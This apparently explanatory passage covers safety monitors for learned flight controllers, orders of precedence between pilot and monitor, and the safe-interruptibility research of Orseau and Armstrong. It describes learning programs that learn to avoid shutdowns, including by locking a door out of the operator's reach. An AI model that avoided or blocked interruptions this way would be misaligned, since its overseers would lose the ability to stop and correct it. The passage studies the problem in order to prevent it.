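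The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because the 4-gigabyte table covers far more situations than these prototypes do. A plain table with one byte of advice per situation would take only about 2 megabytes for the horizontal system and 36 for the vertical one, less than the safety nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 megabytes. The method has not yet been shown to save memory at full scale.

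### When the monitor also filters the pilot

A monitor that filters only the learned controller's commands does not oppose the pilot's stick commands. If it also filters the pilot's commands, as Guardrails did, it is itself an automatic override, even if engineers added it to restrain a neural network. When the VISTA pilot commanded a roll towards the geofence, the aircraft barely rolled, as it would have with a hard limit on bank angle.

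The manufacturer of a new US airliner would therefore have the same duties as for envelope protection. These include making disclosures to the FAA and in the manuals, and giving pilots a usable way to stop a false activation.

A monitor's behavior is easier to disclose than a network's, because engineers wrote down the rule that triggers the monitor. A manual could state that, at a descent rate of 100 meters per second, the monitor starts raising the nose at 450 meters above the floor and commands the full pull-up at 250 meters. Guardrails would need a longer description, because its blending has no sharp starting point and depends on a simulated turn. A display of λ, the backup's share of control, would show pilots how much of their own command was reaching the aircraft.

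### Orders of precedence

Under F3269, a person can act as either the complex function, which the monitor can override, or the recovery function, which takes over when the monitor rejects the automation. The standard therefore does not determine whether the pilot or the monitor should prevail. Nagarajan and colleagues leave the problems specific to piloted aircraft for future work.

The table compares four arrangements in two situations. In one, the monitor and the learned controller share a height sensor that reads 200 meters too low. In the other, the learned controller fails while the pilot is not paying attention.

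| Who prevails, highest first | Shared sensor reads too low | Sudden handover to an inattentive pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, monitor, learned controller | The pilot can stop a false pull-up | The backup flies until the pilot takes over, but the pilot's first inputs have no protection |
| Monitor, pilot, learned controller | The pilot cannot stop a false pull-up with the normal controls | The monitor limits a startled pilot's inputs |
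| Monitor, learned controller, pilot | The pilot can stop neither the monitor nor the learned controller | The pilot cannot take over from a faulty controller that stays within the monitor's limits |
| Monitor, pilot, learned controller, but a deliberate action by the pilot overrules the monitor | A false pull-up lasts until the pilot recognizes it and acts | The monitor limits startled inputs unless the pilot deliberately overrules it |

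A sensor that reads too high is more dangerous in this example, because the monitor does not trigger when the learned controller descends below the floor. Only the pilot or a separate warning system can prevent this, so the worst of the four arrangements is the one that lets the learned controller overrule the pilot.

A fault in a shared sensor can also give both programs wrong data at once. The input manager in F3269 can catch some of these faults by checking whether the measurements are consistent. If the height reading freezes during a descent at 100 meters per second, after one second it will differ by 100 meters from the height calculated from the vertical speed. A constant error of 200 meters in the height reading would pass this check, because the change in height would still match the vertical speed. A monitor for a dangerous function therefore needs at least one independent source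 of data.

The pilot should not be the only recovery function, because a pilot who is suddenly handed control needs time to respond. If that takes five seconds during the same descent, the aircraft loses 500 meters before the pull-up begins and needs 750 meters in all. One of the standard's examples is a machine-learning autopilot for light aircraft. An automatic backup takes over first, and the pilot is the second backup, who can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. Experimental aircraft have long relied on a human safety pilot alone, but that pilot is there specifically to watch for trouble, unlike an airline pilot several hours into a flight.

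The fourth arrangement seems best for most piloted aircraft. It protects against a pilot's startled reaction but still lets the pilot overrule the monitor when it is wrong. However, no order of precedence helps much if the harm occurs within a second or two, as on Qantas 72.

### How interruptions can bias learning

When an operator takes over from a controller that learns while it runs, the takeover also changes the data the controller learns from. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test problems for learning programs, defines the goal as a program that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

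*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains while the robot is outside, and a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider carrying boxes more important. The shutdowns reduced its reward for going outside just as a penalty would, although nobody meant them as a judgment on its work.

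This can happen even if the robot does not understand what a shutdown is. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a learning program might discover by chance that locking a door leads to longer trials and more reward, because the operator can no longer reach the switch. Turning off learning during the interruption may not help, since the program can still learn from the longer trials.

Orseau and Armstrong call a program safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it approaches the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on how the program updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action by adding the immediate reward r to a discounted value of what follows:

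Q-learning: r + γ · (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ · (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose the reward r is 1, the discount γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and the operator forces an action worth 2. Q-learning records 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, as if the operator had not intervened. Sarsa records 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it learns to avoid situations in which operators intervene. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, its update uses an action that its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

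### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. An aircraft does not meet this condition, because no action leads back from a crash. The program must also keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely, which no airline would allow in flight. The reward must already describe the task correctly, so the result does not help with a controller that has the wrong goal.

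The least suitable assumption for aviation concerns the override itself. To make sure that the program keeps exploring, Orseau and Armstrong let it ignore some interruptions at random, and the share it obeys rises towards 100% only over time. In one of their schedules, the chance of ignoring an interruption can be as high as

1 / log(t)

after t steps. After a million steps, that is still about 7%. A faster schedule uses one divided by the square root of the number of visits to the same situation, which takes 100 million visits to reach 1 in 10,000. Designers can choose a smaller constant than one, at the cost of slower exploration, but a pilot's disconnect button has to work every time from the first flight.

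The definition also leaves out preparation for a handover, which pilots need. A program that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for one, for example by keeping the aircraft in trim. Orseau and Armstrong raise a similar issue for scheduled interruptions and suggest it may require a completely different solution.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, including those that adjust a controller's behavior directly instead of estimating the value of each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* says that policy gradient methods, one such family, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes helps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to several programs that learn together.

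A monitor's corrections can distort learning too. For example, a learned controller might propose a steep dive, and the monitor might substitute a pull-up, after which the flight continues safely. If the controller records only its own proposal, it may learn that diving there is harmless, so it has to record the command that reached the actuators.

Freezing a controller before flight, as EASA expects for airliners, prevents it from changing in the air but does not remove the bias. Developers may later retrain it on recorded flights, some of which contain pilot overrides. Leaving out the overrides can also introduce bias, because pilots tend to take over in difficult conditions and the new version would be trained on less data from those conditions. Developers should therefore mark each override in the recordings and test the retrained version in the conditions that led pilots to take over.
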